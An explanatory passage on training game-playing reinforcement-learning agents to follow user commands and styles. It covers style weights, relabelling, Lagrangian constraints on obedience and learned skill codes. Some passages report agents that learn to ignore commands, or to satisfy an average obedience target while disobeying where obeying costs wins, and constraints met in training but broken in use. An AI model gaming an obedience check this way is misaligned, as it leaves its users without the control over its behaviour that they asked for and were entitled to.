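| Six weapons | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Seven machine states | 0.41–0.85 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Three kinds of part | 0.37–0.60 | 0.94–0.97 |
| No style | – | 1.00 |

In the baseline run, with no active style, the agent did an average of 0.1 points of melee damage per battle, compared with 1,772 under the melee command. Even a low style score can reflect a real change. Shock scored only 0.41, but damage to stunned machines rose from 215 points to 888. Damage counts towards this score only after the agent has stunned the machine, so a score near 1 may be impossible.

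The agent also coped fairly well with unfamiliar enemies, some pairs of styles, and changes of command in mid-battle, although it had nearly always practised one style per battle in training.

### Learning from the same battle under another command

Suppose Aloy is fighting under the melee command and a trap happens to damage the machine. Those few seconds earn no style reward, but they are a good example of how to follow the trap command. The training program can replace the melee command with the trap command in its stored record, recompute the reward, and train on the same moment again.

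This relabelling is possible because the command doesn't change how the game works, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains for commands that name a goal. A trap does the same damage whatever the user asked for. Relabelling also requires a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen under a different command. Sony's algorithm can, but Sun and colleagues used one that learns from fresh play by the current policy, so they couldn't simply have added relabelling.

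Each time Sony's training program took a moment from its store, it kept the original command and added four newly drawn ones, so the agent learned from five versions of each moment. More versions would have covered more styles but slowed training.

Capobianco and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method and tested each variant against the two hardest machines, averaging over five training runs:

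- Without relabelling, both the win rate and the style score fell sharply. With one extra command instead of four, the agent won less often than with four but still did better than with none.
- Drawing all 18 weights independently in every battle also reduced performance significantly.
- Practising each style only at the strength later used in the test was worse than practising it at many strengths.
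- Storing the key moments of each style separately, so that training could draw on all of them evenly, made almost no difference.

The result about strengths surprised the researchers, because the agent with fixed strengths had trained on exactly the commands used in the test. They attributed the difference to more varied training. The result about independent weights is less general than it looks, because every test battle used a single style. An agent trained on mixtures of styles might have done better in a test of mixtures.

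It is less clear how far relabelling can replace practice. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) let their agent act only on its main objective and relabelled the results with altered rewards. This made it better at the main objective, and they report that it could also adjust to related objectives without more training. Capobianco and colleagues dispute the second claim, saying that the agent handles the other rewards poorly without further training. One likely reason is that an agent that always fights from a distance collects few examples of what happens at close range, and relabelling can't supply them. Sony's agent, by contrast, acted on all its commands while collecting experience.

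### The price of obedience

A user who insists on a weak style should expect to lose more often. When Capobianco and colleagues raised the melee weight step by step, the win rate fell from nearly 100% to 40%. It fell less in the main test, where melee still won 83% of battles at about 95% of the maximum weight. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Some of the loss might come from making one network learn 18 styles. To check this, the researchers chose five styles with low win rates or low style scores and trained a specialist network for each.

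| Style | Style score: shared network | Style score: specialist | Win rate: shared network | Win rate: specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

For melee, traps and the Boltblaster, specialising raised the win rate by only three percentage points. Most of the drop in win rate therefore seems to come from the style itself, since fighting a huge machine with a spear is difficult for any agent. The shock specialist obeyed more but won much less, so which agent is better depends on whether the user cares more about obedience or winning. The canister specialist obeyed less and won less. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles can help an agent understand the game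 and explore more of it, which can outweigh the benefit of concentrating on one.

Before choosing a style weight, a user can measure how it affects a trained agent's win rate, without retraining. The user runs a batch of battles at each of several evenly spaced weights, plots the win rate against the style score, and drops any setting that another one beats on both measures. The remaining points form a curve along which a higher style score means fewer wins. A studio that wants a spear-fighting companion who wins at least 90% of the time would take the highest melee weight that still meets that limit. The curve depends on the opponent, however. Over all 20 commands, Sony's agent won every battle against one of the weaker machines but only 57% against the strongest opponent, the Slaughterspine, so a weight that works against the weaker machine may lose too many battles against the Slaughterspine.

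Sony's driving agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 has weights for saving tyres and fuel. At the highest settings, it could go up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but it was 2 to 3 seconds a lap slower. Whether this shortens the total time depends on the race. Suppose a race has 16 laps, and tyres last 10 laps at full speed or 16 with maximum care. At 2.5 seconds a lap, maximum care adds 40 seconds and avoids one stop, so it is faster only if a stop takes more than 40 seconds. These race figures are invented, and the example leaves out how worn tyres slow the car, but a team could do the same calculation with real figures.

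### Asking for an amount instead of a weight

A weight sets how much a behaviour is worth to the agent, but users often think in terms of how much of the behaviour they want to see. The football manager may want 180 passes a match and has to find the right weights by trial and error. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) made this criticism of their own earlier agent in *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation*, writing that there was no straightforward way to know which weights would reproduce the style of a given group of players.

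Their second agent receives targets for five statistics, such as shots and stabs per turn. The targets are relative to human players on the same level, so a command can set the shot target to match the players who shoot the most. The agent earns reward for moving closer to the targets and is penalized at the end for any remaining distance. The human data came from 25 people and only needed to include summary statistics, not full recordings.

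On the seven training levels, this agent's statistics matched the human ones better than the first agent's did, with a KL divergence of 6.69 against 9.34. On two new levels the advantage disappeared, at 9.74 against 9.38, although a related measure still slightly favoured the new agent. Seven levels give an agent few examples from which to learn what counts as a lot of shooting on any level. The researchers also warn that in a long game an agent can reach the right totals in unexpected ways.

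Sony's work also uses targets in places. A simulated walking figure takes a step length between 0.3 and 0.65 metres as its command, and a version of the racing agent takes the distance it should keep from other cars. Targets suit behaviour that has a natural unit, but a weight is easier to write for something like a weapon preference.

Other styles are hard to express as either. *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) argues that rewards for how an agent acts are much harder to design by hand than rewards for what it should achieve, so its method learns the style rewards from recorded demonstrations. For each style, a second network learns to tell the agent's actions from an expert's. The agent earns more reward when its actions resemble the expert's, and a number in the command scales this reward just as θᵢ does. The user can still adjust the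 strength of each style, but the designer again needs recordings of every style.

### What a builder has to decide

A builder first has to decide how many styles to support, since each one needs a reward, a range and enough practice. Sun and colleagues note that methods for balancing several objectives usually handle two to four, so ten styles in football and 18 in Horizon are ambitious. Splitting a style into finer parts lets the user give more specific commands but also produces more interactions like the one between Spacing and Pass. A builder might reasonably start with the few differences that users ask for most often.

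The next decision is whether to draw the weights independently or activate one style at a time. With 18 independent weights, the agent almost never practises one style on its own. If "near zero" means within a tenth of a weight's range, the chance that 17 particular weights are all near zero is 0.1¹⁷. If users will ask for one style at a time, the training needs to include that case deliberately. Independent draws give the football team plenty of relevant practice, because its manager normally sets all ten parameters together and a neutral setting is 0.5, not 0. Sony also drew the weights independently for its racing agent, which has only a handful of styles, and a driver may well want to combine them.

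Finally, a builder can train each style at one fixed strength or over a continuous range. Sony's ablation supports using a range even for users who will only ever want one strength. A range also makes it possible to choose how to balance obeying commands against winning. In the racing game, Capobianco and colleagues included exact zeros and some negative weights so that the agent would learn to distinguish no preference from a slight one. They warn that without these values, the agent could settle on an average way of driving that only partly fits either request.

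## Training an agent to obey and to win

A style weight or an adherence reward is a bonus for obeying. As the passing example showed, it changes the agent's behavior only if it outweighs the lost chance of winning. Leenders and colleagues object to bonuses in competitive games for this reason. The designer has to guess a bonus large enough to matter but not so large that the agent neglects the game.

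The right penalty sizes get harder to guess as requirements are added. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a goal in a small arena while following additional rules, such as looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. They gave each rule a penalty and tried seven sizes for each. With two rules, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that followed all the rules and navigated well. With a third rule, about energy, none of the 343 combinations did.

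The alternative is to state how often the agent must obey and let the training program find the weight. The agent then tries to win as often as it can while meeting that minimum.

### Writing obedience as a constraint

Leenders and colleagues write the objective for their MicroRTS player roughly as follows:

maximise J_game(π) subject to ρ_c(π) ≥ τ_c for every command c.

Here J_game is the expected total game reward, ρ_c is the success rate of command c, and τ_c is the target for that rate. The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

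L(π, λ) = J_game(π) + Σ λ_c (ρ_c(π) − τ_c), with every λ_c ≥ 0.

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multipliers λ_c to lower it. A multiplier grows when its command falls short of the target, because the bracket is then negative, and shrinks when the command exceeds the target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. It works like the weight on a bonus in the policy's objective, except that training keeps changing it.

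In MicroRTS, every multiplier starts at 0.30 and every target is 0.80. After each batch of games, the program updates a running average of the success rate, with 90% of the weight on the old average. It then adds 0.01 times the shortfall to the multiplier. Suppose the average for HEAVY stands at 0.50 and the latest batch has 12 successes, 5 failures and 3 timeouts (these counts are invented):

- latest success rate: 12 / 20 = 0.60
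- new average: 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.51
- new multiplier: 0.30 + 0.01 × (0.80 − 0.51) = 0.3029

A single update barely changes the multiplier, but if the average stayed at 0.51, the multiplier would reach its upper limit of 1.0 after about 240 of the roughly 8,370 updates in the training run.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed weight is the same as an adjustable multiplier with its step size set to zero. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights hit the target, but the adjustable multiplier did with 15 of 20 step sizes. They also show that some problems have no correct fixed weight, because the best solution ignores the requirement below a certain weight and goes much further than required above it. The football team in the earlier worked example jumped between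 plans similarly.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that, with unlimited data, adjusting the policy and the multipliers together leads in theory to the best policy that meets the constraints. Real training runs have limited data and can go wrong in several ways.

Obedience can oscillate around its target. The multiplier adds up past shortfalls, so it is still high when the agent first reaches the target. The agent then obeys more than it has to, the multiplier falls, and obedience can drop below the target again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) dampens these swings by also basing the multiplier on the current shortfall and how fast it is changing.

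An impossible command can make learning collapse. This happened when Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, because the multiplier kept growing. Rescaling the weights to keep them bounded prevented the collapse. Even achievable commands can keep an agent from learning its task. Given five achievable rules at once, their agent followed all five but never learned to reach the goal. It learned to do both after they added a constraint requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of attempts.

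### Following commands that hurt

In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Wang and Wu (2022) made an early attempt to apply constraints to commands in a strategy game. They wanted an agent for MiniRTS that plays to win and still follows commands in plain English, including bad ones. In their example, only a few enemy units remain and the obvious order is "attack", but the human commander orders a retreat, and the agent should obey.

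They had no program that could judge whether the agent had obeyed an order like "attack", so they relied on the recordings of human pairs that come with MiniRTS. The constraint limits how far the agent's behaviour may depart from those recordings:

maximise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] with no command given, subject to E[ −log π(a|s, c) ] ≤ δ over the recorded games.

The second expression is the imitation penalty that AlphaStar's training also used. The limit δ leaves some slack because the people in the recordings often played poorly, winning only 47.2% of their games against weak opponents.

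The agent practises winning without commands. Xu and colleagues also tried giving it random commands during this practice, or commands from a model of the human commanders, but both methods produced agents that ignored commands. Inconsistent commands usually reduce the chance of winning, so an agent rewarded only for winning learns to disregard them.

Their algorithm, RED, separates the two kinds of learning:

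1. Start from a network that imitates the human recordings.
2. Let it play without commands and improve by reinforcement learning, and save the games it wins.
3. Train it by imitation on the human recordings, with their commands, and on an equal amount of its own winning play.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for 40 rounds in all.

RED has no multiplier, so the researchers controlled the imitation penalty through the mix of data in step 3. They kept the penalty within 10% of that for a purely imitating network. They hoped the fighting skills learned in step 2 would carry over to commanded play, because one network handles both.

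The table compares the share of games won by RED and three alternatives. "RL only" starts from imitation and then trains only to win. "Switch" uses an imitating network when it has a command and the RL-only network when it doesn't. "Joint" trains on winning and imitation at the same time, with a fixed weight on imitation.

| Commands given | RL only | Switch | Joint | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the best units against this enemy | 89.3% | 78.7% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
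| None | 57.5% | 57.5% | 51.8% | 57.8% |
| Random | 53.3% | 12.3% | 32.3% | 29.8% |
| Build the worst units against this enemy | 15.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

RED won more often than pure imitation under good commands and, unlike Joint, did no worse without a command. Its low win rates under random commands are weak evidence of obedience, though Xu and colleagues treat them as a sign of it. According to the supplement to *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2022), RED won only 24.7% of games when a marker for "unknown word" replaced every word of the good commands. Any strange text seems to make the agent play worse, even if it contains nothing to obey. The difference between the best and worst units, 92.6% against 0.9%, is better evidence because the two sets of commands are of the same kind and differ in what they ask for. By that measure, the RL-only agent also kept some response to commands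 from its initial imitation.

In a direct test, the agents received orders to build a particular unit at the start of the game. RED succeeded 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the unit. The RL-only agent succeeded 82% to 99% of the time, so the two differed little on this easy task.

The supplement also shows that obeying and winning conflict. As the fixed weight on imitation in Joint rose from 0 to 2, the win rate without commands fell from 57.5% to 48.4%. Adjusting the weight during training, as a multiplier does, brought Joint's rate back to 57.7% and raised RED's to 61.2%.

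Thirty student volunteers then played with four of the agents and ranked them by how well they followed commands. A rank of 1 is best, and random ranking would average 2.5. The average ranks were 2.3 for RED, 2.4 for Switch, 2.5 for Joint and 2.8 for RL only. The differences are small, and the researchers suspect that many volunteers favoured whichever agent they tried first. In games the volunteers tried to win, RED did clearly better than Switch and Joint and about as well as RL only.

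One volunteer's game shows why someone might want an obedient agent. Dragons are expensive, and agents trained only to win tend to build cheaper soldiers. The volunteer told RED to build guard towers until the base was safe, then to build a workshop, then dragons, and finally to scout the map. The dragons found the enemy and won. In later work, *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had a language model give commands to the trained RED agent. The agent performed nearly as well as it did with the scripted best commands.

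### Sixteen commands with deadlines

Leenders and colleagues replaced the human recordings with tests that a program can run on the game state. A full command to their MicroRTS executor fills four slots, which allow 4 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 192 combinations. Time is measured in ticks, the steps of the game.

| Slot | Commands | Example of a criterion | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | STABILIZE, GROW, HOLD, DOUBLE_BARRACKS | GROW: at least one more worker than at the start | 300 ticks |
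| Army composition | LIGHT, HEAVY, RANGED and the three pairs | LIGHT_HEAVY: each type at least 25% of new soldiers, together at least 80% | 1,300 ticks |
| Posture | OFFENSE, DEFENSE, SPLIT, FLANK | DEFENSE: army in a defensive position at least 60% of the time | 300 ticks |
| Worker policy | ECON_ONLY, HARASS | HARASS: a worker in the enemy's half for 40 checks in a row | 240 ticks |

Each command opens a time window that ends in success, failure or timeout. If a new command interrupts the window, the program leaves it out of the success rate. Posture windows count only the ticks when the player has enough soldiers to take up the posture. A success applies only to its own window. For example, an agent that adds one worker soon after receiving GROW has met the command, and it doesn't have to add another until someone issues GROW again.

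The executor usually earns 12 points for a success and loses 8 for a timeout or 6 for an outright failure. It also earns smaller rewards for progress, such as starting to produce the right soldiers. These rewards help it learn, but the multipliers depend only on the success rates, so partial progress can't reduce the incentive to finish.

After each action, the program estimates how much better things went than predicted, once for the game and once for each slot. It rescales the five estimates to a common spread, multiplies each slot's estimate by the multiplier of the current command, and adds all five. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain that the rescaling should come first because, if a program adds up the weighted rewards and then rescales the total, changing one multiplier also alters the influence of all the others.

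By the end of training, the multipliers for GROW, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY were 0.20, 0.83, 0.05 and 0.31. They sum to 1.39, compared with a weight of 1 for the game itself, so obedience strongly influenced what the executor learned.

The executor may be unable to carry out some commands however high the multiplier goes, and pushing harder would then only distract it from the game. If a command stays below target for 100 updates with its multiplier near the limit and its success rate doesn't improve by more than 0.02, the program therefore drops the multiplier to its minimum of 0.05. Normal updates resume once the success rate improves. This rule of thumb doesn't prove that the command is impossible.

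No command was stalled at the end of training. All 16 success rates were between 0.75 and 1.00, and seven multipliers had fallen to the minimum, although some of these commands, such as OFFENSE, changed nothing in play. The constraints alone also don't account for all the commands that did work. For army composition, the network has an extra component that learns directly from the commanded unit type, and the program adds a fixed boost when a command requests a single type. GROW also changed play, but without either of these additions.

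### Choosing the command

The program that selects the commands keeps separate win statistics for each combination, type of opponent and stage of the game. It estimates the opponent's type from what its units have seen, such as enemy barracks or attacking workers, and usually reconsiders its selection every 150 ticks. After the opening, it normally changes one slot at a time.

During training, the selector uses Thompson sampling, a way of balancing known successes against untested options. For each combination, it randomly draws a win rate from the range that past results support. A combination with 6 wins in 10 games has a wider range than one with 60 in 100, so the selector sometimes draws a very high value for it and tries it again. The selector then favours the less used ones among the combinations that score close to the best. In the final matches, it uses the average estimates instead.

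Random schedules supply all commands for the first 40% of training and in 40% of games after that. If the selector chose every command, the executor would get little practice with those the selector rarely picks.

### Matches against an agent without commands

For comparison, the researchers trained a flat agent, which takes no commands, with the same basic network, opponents and number of training steps. Each agent then played 100 games against each of 12 opponents. The last column below shows the executor with one command held for the whole game. The researchers picked that command for each opponent from earlier trial games. The win rates leave out draws.

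| Opponent | Met in training? | Flat agent | With selector | Fixed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI, 2023 competition winner | No | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TMA, 2024 competition winner | Yes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| agent_sota, a learned player | Yes | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| obiBotKenobi, a 2023 runner-up | No | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| coacAI, 2020 competition winner | Yes | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

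Every version won at least 95% of its games against the other seven opponents. The executor with its selector won 97 of 100 games against the flat agent.

The selector contributed little to this. The fixed commands did about as well as the selector, with no statistically significant difference against any opponent. One command for all opponents, GROW with LIGHT, averaged 0.92, and choosing the best command for each opponent gave no measurable gain on fresh games. The selector opened every game with the same combination and never changed the posture.

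Only coacAI gave it a clear reason to switch. RANGED won every game against coacAI, and HEAVY won none. RANGED scored just 0.11 against obiBotKenobi. (A sentence in the paper assigns the 0.11 to coacAI, but its table of results by command shows that it belongs to obiBotKenobi.)

Leenders and colleagues conclude that the gain came from training the executor with commands and then giving it a good one. The choice of army may explain much of the gain. Against obiBotKenobi and agent_sota, the flat agent built mostly ranged soldiers and won 55% and 61% of its games. The executor scored only 0.11 and 0.25 against them when told to build ranged soldiers, so it was not the better player in every style. But it had also practised light armies, which worked much better against these two opponents.

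The size of the gain is uncertain because each method had only one training run and all the matches took place on one map, from one side. Some results also provide less evidence than 100 games would suggest. For example, the flat agent's 100 wins against TMA consisted of six distinct games, repeated.

### Choosing between a bonus and a constraint

| | Bonus | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The designer sets | What obeying is worth | How often the agent must obey |
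| Training determines | How often the agent obeys | How much winning it gives up |
| The program must measure | The rewarded behaviour | Whether each command succeeded, or how closely play matches human examples |

A constraint therefore requires a good test of obedience, which counter-attacking football still lacks. Human examples are also a flawed test. Xu and colleagues found that an agent with a lower imitation penalty didn't always predict human actions better, and they call the penalty a potentially very misleading signal of obedience.

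Even with a good test, an agent can meet a constraint on its average success rate while often disobeying against strong opponents. Suppose 70% of the time windows come from games against weak opponents and 30% from games against strong ones. An agent that always obeys against the weak opponents and obeys a third of the time against the strong ones has a success rate of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.8. It meets the target but disobeys where obeying most reduces its chance of winning, and the reward for winning pushes it towards that pattern. A designer could set a separate target for each group of opponents, but would need enough games against each group to measure the success rate. The average also covers only training, and Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model can meet a constraint in training and violate it in use.

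They advise using constraints for firm requirements and weights for preferences. For example, a style weight works for a player who wants a somewhat more cautious companion, but a game studio that needs a character to stay out of a certain area would use a constraint. The football manager who wants 180 passes a match could set that number as a constraint instead of searching for the passing weight that produces it.

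The obedience target in the MicroRTS system is fixed before training, so a user can't later ask for 95% instead of 80%. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy that takes a safety limit as an input and trains on a range of limits, so a user can choose one after training. The same idea could let a manager decide how strictly a team must follow its commands.

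## Strategy codes the agent learns for itself, and whether people can read them

Style rewards and pass-or-fail tests both start from a list of behaviours that somebody wrote, and the list can leave things out. The ten football settings that Sun and colleagues chose, for example, don't include the side of an attack. A designer can avoid the list by giving the agent a set of codes that mean nothing at first and training it to play differently under each one. The agent may then find strategies that nobody would have thought to list. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests this approach for cases where rewards are rare or nobody knows the tasks in advance.

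### Training with a network that guesses the code

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called DIAYN and tested it on simulated robots. The agent gets no reward for any task. Instead, a second network, the discriminator, predicts which code the agent is following from the situation it has reached. The agent gets more reward when the prediction is good, so it learns to reach different situations under different codes.

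This raises the mutual information between the code C and the situation S:

I(S; C) = H(C) − H(C|S).

The entropy H(C) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing any play, and H(C|S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the situation. With four equally likely codes, H(C) is log 4, or about 1.39. The mutual information is 1.39 if every situation identifies the code, since H(C|S) is then 0, and it is 0 if all four codes lead to the same play.

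DIAYN adds a bonus, H(A|S, C), for acting as randomly as possible under each code. Random actions blur small differences between codes, so the codes have to lead to very different situations to stay recognisable.

Suppose the simulated football team trained this way with four codes. One training step might go as follows, with invented probabilities:

1. The program draws code 3 at random and keeps it for the whole match.
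2. The team plays with code 3 as an input. At one moment, all its players are in their own half.
3. The discriminator receives the players' positions but not the code. It gives the four codes probabilities of 0.15, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.10.
4. The team's reward for that moment is log q(c|s) − log p(c), where q is the discriminator's probability for the true code and p is the chance of drawing it. This comes to log 0.60 − log 0.25, or about 0.88.
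5. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that led there more likely under code 3. The program also trains the discriminator to give code 3 a higher probability in that situation.

A guess of 0.25, which is chance level, would have added nothing to the team's reward, and a guess of 0.10 would have subtracted 0.92. At the start of training, the four codes produce nearly the same play. The discriminator detects accidental differences and the reward strengthens them, which makes later guesses easier.

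The program draws all codes equally often throughout training. Eysenbach and colleagues found that an earlier method, which also learned how often to draw each code, soon drew only a handful and stopped training the rest.

A simulated cheetah trained with DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many curved paths, but none of its codes made it walk in a straight line. A user who needed it to walk straight would have had to train it further or combine several codes.

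### Codes for a whole team

*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses learned codes in small StarCraft II battles where each unit acts on what it can see. All the units receive the same code at the start of a battle and keep it until the end, so they can commit to a joint plan. They still earn the game's own reward, and another network learns to choose the code based on the starting position.

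In the main version, the discriminator receives the record of a whole battle instead of a single moment. That would help with a tactic like counter-attacking, since a team that only defends and a team waiting to counter-attack look alike until they win the ball. But in most of the researchers' scenarios, having the discriminator guess at every step worked about as well.

In one test, two soldiers could reach an enemy through a short or a long corridor, and the researchers closed the short one after 5 million training steps. MAVEN had linked the long corridor with one of its codes and adapted quickly. QMIX, the method MAVEN builds on, has no codes and did not recover. In another scenario, the researchers compared two versions of MAVEN that drew codes at random, and the one without the mutual-information term did worse. They explain that without this term all the codes can end up producing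 the same joint behaviour.

Later methods give players separate codes. *Hierarchical Strategies for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ibrahim and Fayad, 2022) gives each player one continuous code for its own behaviour, gives all players a shared set of codes for their relations to one another, and replaces these codes at regular intervals. A team using this method won more than 95% of its full matches in Google Research Football. In *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (2026), each player has a numbered skill from a library that grows as the team meets new tasks. In another design, a coach network sends learned vectors to the players, which raises further questions about how to deliver orders.

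Some recent work uses learned codes to represent teammates. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) uses mutual information to keep practice partners different from one another. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent for a version of the two-player cooking game Overcooked. A network compresses recordings of play into codes, which a standard clustering method sorts into numbered types. During a game, the agent works out which type best predicts its partner's actions and plays the matching response.

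In all these systems a program chooses the code. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed for people to use. Its simulated robots learn by playing one-against-one games such as sumo, air hockey and boxing against earlier versions of themselves. During training, one policy picks one of five or six skills every ten steps, and another turns that skill into movement. The movement policy receives the game's reward plus a mutual-information reward. After training, a person picks the skill instead, using one key for each.

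### Why the codes have no names

Code 3 in one training run need not match code 3 in the next, because the training objective doesn't depend on how the codes are numbered. Swapping the labels of codes 1 and 3 in both the trained policy and the discriminator leaves the discriminator's guesses as good as before, so the objective has the same value. Four codes can be numbered in 24 equally good ways, and six in 720.

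Continuous codes have the same problem with rotation. The objective in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) rewards each step by

(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ c,

where φ is a learned summary of the situation and s′ is the next situation. The agent earns more when the summary moves in the direction of the code c. Rotating φ and c together by a matrix R changes nothing, because (Rφ)ᵀ(Rc) = φᵀRᵀRc = φᵀc. If all directions of c are equally likely, no direction is special. One number in the code might then mix "defend deeper" with "pass more", and another training run could mix them differently.

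The objective also leaves open which differences the codes should capture. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, without the bonus for randomness, an optimal way to divide a square grid between two codes is to give one the top half and the other the bottom half. A left-right split is just as good. A football team's codes could likewise separate attack from defence or one wing from the other.

The differences may not even be ones that a player would name. Here are three invented teams with four codes each:

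| Code | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defends deep and counter-attacks | One defender stays 1 m from the touchline | Defends deep and counter-attacks |
| 2 | Presses high | The same defender stays 3 m away | Presses high |
| 3 | Builds up with short passes | 5 m away | Builds up with short passes |
| 4 | Attacks down the left | 7 m away | Same as code 3 |
| Mutual information | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.04 |

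Team B plays the same football under every code, except for where one defender stands. But a discriminator given exact positions can always identify the code, so Team B gets the same score as Team A. Team C has three useful strategies but scores lower, because half the time the discriminator can't distinguish code 3 from code 4, which leaves an average uncertainty of ½ log 2, or about 0.35.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable. Their remedy is the bonus for randomness, but in Team B one defender could hold its position while the other players moved at random. Rho and colleagues argue that mutual information mainly determines which behaviour belongs to which code, and that something else has to produce useful behaviour. They use the reward for winning, which discourages codes that lead to bad play but wouldn't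 rule out Team B if the defender's position made little difference to the result.

High mutual information therefore shows that a code changes something, which is useful for measuring fidelity, but it doesn't show that a manager would notice the change. Learned codes can't undergo semantic drift the way named commands can, because they have no original meaning to lose.

### A map drawn from human games

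Codes can also come from human play without anyone naming the strategies. Justesen, González Duque and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations*, took 7,777 recorded StarCraft II games played by Terran against Zerg. For each game, they calculated the share of the Terran army made up by each of 15 unit types. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce the 15 shares to two coordinates. Each game became a point on a plane, and games with similar armies were generally close together.

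A network trained to predict what the human player built next from the situation and the game's coordinates was right about 48% of the time, no better than a network without the coordinates. But the network with coordinates lets a user pick a point on the map to get a particular kind of army.

The researchers tested this at the centres of four clusters of human games. The network made only the production decisions, and a simple script did everything else, including the fighting. Each version played 100 games against the game's Easy opponent. The table shows the average number of units each version produced per game.

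| Point on the map | Marines | Hellions | Siege Tanks | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 10, Hellions and other vehicles | 2.4 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 27 |
| Cluster 11, almost only Marines | 81.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 76 |
| Cluster 30, Marines and tanks | 41.6 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 47 |
| Cluster 32, mixed army with fewer Marines | 7.1 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 16 |
| Network without coordinates | 44.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 41 |

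The chosen point clearly changed production, though individual games varied a lot, and the resulting army did not always closely match the one requested. Justesen and colleagues located each version's average army on the map and measured its distance from the requested cluster's centre. The distance was 0.05 for cluster 11 and 0.29 for cluster 30. The army requested from cluster 30 was almost as close to the centre of cluster 11, at 0.31.

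They also trained a separate network for each of these clusters, using the 74 to 189 human games it contained. Three of the four came closer to the requested style than the shared network, but none won more than 18 games. The shared network had learned from all the recordings and better handled situations that were rare within a single cluster. When a program chose among the four points after each game, it mostly chose cluster 11 and won 61 of 100 games.

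This map is easier to read than a DIAYN code because a user can look up the human games near any point. The same recordings also produce the same axes each time, though an axis may be reversed. But the map reduces 15 shares to two numbers, so quite different armies may end up at the same point. Justesen and colleagues also tried a one-dimensional map and found that neighbouring points could stand for very different play. Like AlphaStar's z, the map can't express when to attack, in this case because the designers built it from army composition.

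### Finding out what a code does

The simplest method is to play many matches with each code against the same opponents and tabulate what happens. Poupart and colleagues did this for separately trained football teams. The pressing team won the ball back about 92 times a match and the most patient team 26 times, a clear difference. Their average shots, 10.6 and 7.2, don't clearly separate them because the reported spread was larger than the difference. A table also shows only what somebody chose to count. A table of passes and shots would make Team B's four codes look identical, which is what the manager needs to know, but it would miss a preference for the left wing.

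With continuous codes, a researcher can sample a few hundred, play matches with each, group the codes whose matches have similar statistics, and watch some matches from each group before naming it. The name describes the group's typical play, but individual codes may differ.

Testing each code on its own can miss behavior that appears only when the agent switches codes. When Rho and colleagues held one skill constant, their air-hockey arm moved to part of the table and stayed there. It struck the puck by switching between skills. Their boxing robot leaned back when it switched from skill 5 to skill 2, and punched hard when it switched from 2 to 5. A fair description of a code therefore has to cover what the agent does in different situations and after different codes.

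A researcher can check a description by turning it into a readable predictor, such as a short list of if-then rules that predicts the next action from the situation and the code. The rules need testing on new matches. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, extracted rules from networks trained independently on simple control tasks. Of all the rules extracted from a pair of networks, 56% on average appeared in both. But in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. Similar-looking rules are therefore poor evidence that two policies behave alike.

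A user who can't describe a strategy may still have an example of it. Eysenbach and colleagues fed the discriminator a recorded sequence of situations and picked the code with the highest combined probability across the sequence. For the simulated cheetah, the chosen codes reproduced three of four demonstrations but failed on a handstand. A manager could search for a counter-attacking code in the same way, but the search would return a code even if none of them produced counter-attacks.

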